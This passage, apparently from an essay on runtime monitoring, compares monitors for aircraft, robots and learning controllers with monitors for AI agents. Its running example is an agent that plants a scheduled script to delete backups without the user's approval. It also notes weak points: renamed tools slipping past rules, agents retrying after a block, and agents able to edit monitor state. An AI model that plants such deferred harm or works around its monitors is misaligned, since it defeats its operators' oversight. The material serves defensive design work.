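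Even a correct formula can overlook missing events. MonPoly's count of log messages per machine has no entry for a machine that logged nothing, so a comparison of the counts leaves that machine out. The team had to add a count of zero for each known machine. A rule that compares how often agents report their work would need the same addition, or it would ignore an agent that never reports.

The logs also changed over time. Engineers wrote log messages for people to read and freely reworded them, which broke the software that prepares events for the monitor. Moving a message to another place in the program can also change its meaning, even if its wording stays the same. Basin and colleagues wrote tests that trigger the relevant log messages and check how the software processes them. They recommend a fixed format for log entries but consider detecting a change of meaning an open problem.

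This lesson applies even more to agents, because developers often add or rename their tools. If a tool called delete_backup becomes manage_storage, a rule based on the old name may never fire again. A regular test could perform a harmless deletion and check that the monitor recognises it.

The case study also shows how to handle a monitor that starts late. Before monitoring began, the team queried a central registry for the current members of each group and put them at the start of the trace. An operator who installs a monitor after an agent has written scripts could similarly list all existing scripts and scheduled jobs and mark them as unapproved. A monitor started on Saturday would then still catch the cleanup script. Changing a rule later raises a similar problem, because the new rule may need facts that the monitor never stored. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) covers rule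 changes.

Some facts may never be in the log. *Monitoring Compliance Policies over Incomplete and Disagreeing Logs* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2013) addresses logs with missing or contradictory entries. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* describes an algorithm that checks as much of a rule as the current log allows and outputs the rest as a "residual policy". The algorithm is designed for rules that include subjective concepts, such as those in US health-privacy law. A monitor for agents could similarly confirm that the user wrote "clean up the disk" before f ran, and leave a person to decide whether that instruction covered the backups.

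Developers can also build applications that record what the monitor needs. The retrospective by Basin and colleagues describes a framework in which applications track the provenance of every value, in memory and in persistent storage. MonPoly checks each attempt to reveal a value, and the framework blocks those that break the users' rules. This comes close to what detecting deferred harm requires, because the provenance outlasts a session. But it only works for applications written for the framework, and an agent's script can pass through many ordinary programs.

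### An early attempt to detect break-ins

In 2004, Naldurg, Sen and Thati used temporal logic to detect multi-step attacks. Their tool, MONID, used EAGLE, the rule language that Barringer and colleagues had developed. The user writes a formula that holds as long as an attack does not occur, and the tool raises an alarm when the log violates it. EAGLE can store values from earlier events, so a formula can connect steps that involve the same user or machine.

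A rule against stolen login cookies shows how this works. A website gives a browser a cookie, a short piece of data that identifies the user on later visits. If a thief copies the cookie and uses it from another network address, each visit looks normal by itself. The following rule connects them:

G ∀c ∀a ∀b ((use(c, a) ∧ O use(c, b)) → a = b)

The cookie rule requires every use of a cookie c to come from the same address. As with the cleanup rule, the delay between uses doesn't matter. But the rule fires both when a thief uses the cookie from another address and when its owner takes a laptop from home to a café. Both produce the same kind of trace, so the rule needs more information to distinguish them, such as a record that the user logged in again at the café.

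Naldurg and colleagues tested MONID on log files from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which contained staged attacks. The test showed that temporal formulas could describe and detect several known attacks, but not how the tool would handle attacks for which nobody had written a formula. Rules that list known attacks on agents have the same limitation, and base rates make false alarms as serious a problem in monitoring agents as in Axelsson's example.

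### Measuring the distance from a violation

Monitors for machines often check continuous measurements, such as speed or temperature. In 2004, Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for this purpose. Its predicates compare a signal with a number, as in h > 10, where h is a drone's height in metres. Its temporal operators have time limits.

STL can also return a number called the robustness value. A positive value means that the signal satisfies the rule, and a negative value means that it violates it. The size of the number shows by how much. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

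- For h > c, the value is h − c.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger.
- G takes the smallest value in its time window, and F the largest.

Suppose a drone measures its height once a second and records 18, 14, 12, 13 and 16 metres. The rule G(h > 10) requires the height to stay above 10 metres, and the drone's margins are 8, 4, 2, 3 and 6 metres. The smallest is 2, so the drone satisfied the rule with two metres to spare. Measurement errors smaller than two metres cannot have changed the verdict.

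A second rule requires the drone to be above 15 metres at least once in every two-second window that starts in the first three readings:

G[0,2] F[0,2] (h > 15)

| Start of window | Heights in window | Differences from 15 | Value of F (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 18, 14, 12 | 3, −1, −3 | 3 |
| 1 second | 14, 12, 13 | −1, −3, −2 | −1 |
| 2 seconds | 12, 13, 16 | −3, −2, 1 | 1 |

G takes the smallest value in the last column, which is −1. The drone broke the rule, and its best reading in the second window was one metre too low.

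For a machine, a falling robustness value can serve as a warning before a violation. Some harm by agents can be measured the same way. If at least two backups must remain and a script deletes one of six each night, the value falls from 4 to 3, then to 2, and an operator has several days to notice. The original cleanup script deletes all the backups at once, so the value would stay at 4 until the deletion and then fall to −2. A missing approval also has no useful distance to measure, because a user has either approved the script or hasn't.

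### Monitors on aircraft and robots

NASA researchers and their collaborators built R2U2, a monitor for drones and spacecraft. It can run on a reconfigurable chip and read sensor values from the aircraft's internal data connection without sending anything back. Engineers can therefore add it without changing the certified flight software. In 2014, Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann tested it on flight data from NASA's Swift drone.

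R2U2 uses two programs for each formula. One responds immediately with "true", "false" or "maybe", and the other gives a definite answer by a time that the engineers know in advance. For example, if a drone must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of the take-off command, the answer may be "maybe" at first but will be definite after 40 seconds. The cleanup script has no such time limit, because the agent can schedule it for any date.

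A later project used R2U2 to reduce unnecessary stops by Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. The robot had trouble distinguishing between faults in its knee joints, so it kept freezing as a precaution, and each time an operator on the ground had to find the cause before it could move again. Kempa and colleagues reported in 2020 that the existing version of R2U2 needed too many resources for the robot's hardware, so they redesigned it. The new version distinguished the faults by their patterns over time and raised no false alarms in their tests. They could write a specific pattern for each fault because the faults were known and physical.

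Copilot, another NASA-supported tool, translates rules into C programs that use a fixed amount of memory and run in a predictable amount of time. In one of Pike and colleagues' experiments with aircraft equipment, Copilot monitors compared several airspeed sensors so that the system could outvote a faulty one.

Voting among sensors works when they fail independently. Three copies of the same language model may all make the same mistake if they read the same misleading web page, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The service that recorded the user's click is a better second source for checking an approval than another copy of the model, because text in a web page can't change that record.

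The German Aerospace Center has used RTLola on its unmanned research helicopters. RTLola is a language whose rules compute new streams of values from streams of sensor data. Baumeister and colleagues reported in 2020 that they could calculate before flight how much memory a set of rules would need, and then translate the rules into a circuit that does not interfere with the flight software. In 2024, a team that included the electric-aircraft manufacturer Volocopter described using RTLola monitors in log analysis, simulations and test flights.

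A monitor for an AI agent also needs to run separately, where the agent has no write access, because an agent that can edit files on the same computer might also edit the monitor's rules or stored state. The fixed memory limit suits agents less well, because an aircraft has a known number of sensors, while an agent can keep creating files.

### Handing control to something simpler

An alarm on an aircraft is useful only if something can act on it. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simpler, verified controller as a backup. A monitor switches to the backup while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

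The switching rule can come from basic physics. Suppose that a drone is flying towards a boundary at v metres per second. It can accelerate at up to a and brake at b, both in metres per second squared, and the monitor checks it every T seconds. In the worst case, the drone accelerates fully until the next check and only then starts to brake. It then needs this distance to stop:

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

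With v = 10, a = 5, b = 5 and T = 0.1, the result is about 12.05 metres. If the drone is closer than that, the monitor must switch to the simple controller now, because the next check could be too late. The calculation holds even if the complex controller is a neural network that nobody can analyse, because the network cannot make the drone accelerate faster than its motors allow.

F-16 fighter aircraft use a related design, without temporal logic, to avoid hitting the ground. The system predicts the path of an emergency climb, compares it with a map of the terrain and takes control just before the climb would come too late. The US Air Force introduced the system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Waiting until the last moment helps keep false alarms rare, but it requires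 a reliable estimate of when that moment is.

Shielding applies the same idea to individual actions. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues described shields for controllers that learn by trial and error. A shield either offers the controller only safe actions or replaces an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it.

In a simple example, a water tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and once open it must stay open for three seconds. If the controller opens it at 95 litres, nothing spills immediately, but the tank may overflow before the valve can close. A shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 94 litres.

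To find such limits, a program starts with the set of states in which the harm has happened. It adds every state from which the environment could force the system into the set at the next step, whatever the controller does. It repeats this until no more states qualify. The shield then blocks any action that could lead into the set.

The tank's shield is a monitor that can stop deferred harm at the planting step because its designers know the maximum inflow and the valve's timing. It also blocks some harmless actions, since the water may flow in more slowly than the maximum. A comparable shield for the cleanup script would need a model of what f could do and of everything that might run it.

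### How far agents resemble machines

| What monitors for machines rely on | The situation with agents | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Physics limits how soon harm can follow. | One command can delete everything. | Only if someone builds in a delay |
| Sensors report known quantities. | Many predicates depend on what a text means. | For counts, amounts and times |
| A trusted controller can take over. | Nobody has a simple program that can finish any task safely. | In part, by holding an action or restoring a copy |
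| The machine doesn't look for a way around the monitor. | An agent may try another route after a block. | No |
| Most effects stay within the monitored system. | Messages, packages and files reach other systems. | Only for actions that stay behind a gate |

An operator can create some of the missing conditions. Suppose the storage system keeps every deleted backup for 30 days, and neither the agent nor its scripts can shorten this period. If the cleanup script deletes the backups on Sunday, the loss is not final for another 30 days. This gives the operator a time limit comparable to the drone's stopping distance, and restoring the backups is a simple fallback. The retention period doesn't help with harm that nobody can reverse, such as a password sent to a stranger.

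Holding an action is a less reliable fallback, because stopping a job can itself cause harm. Engineers face the same difficulty with aircraft, but they can study a limited set of fallback manoeuvres before the first flight. Operators of agents would have to study fallbacks for each kind of job, which is realistic for routine deletions and payments but not for every task a user might request.

Sensors can be wrong, and attackers can send drones false satellite-navigation signals. Physical limits help expose false readings, since a drone's height can't change by a kilometre in a second. A forged approval breaks no physical limit, so a monitor can check it only by its source.

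Machines also change more slowly than language models. Aircraft makers must provide evidence of safety under standards such as DO-178C, whereas Ferrando points out that language models are continually updated. An update may make a learned prediction of an agent's behaviour inaccurate. The cleanup rule is less affected because it requires the user's approval however the model behaves, although its predicates may still need testing against new tools.

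The second half of the cleanup story resembles the machine cases much more than the first half does. By Sunday, only the scheduler and the script are left. If a gate blocks the job, the scheduler won't try another way to run it, and the operator can decide in advance what happens next, such as leaving the backups alone and notifying the user.
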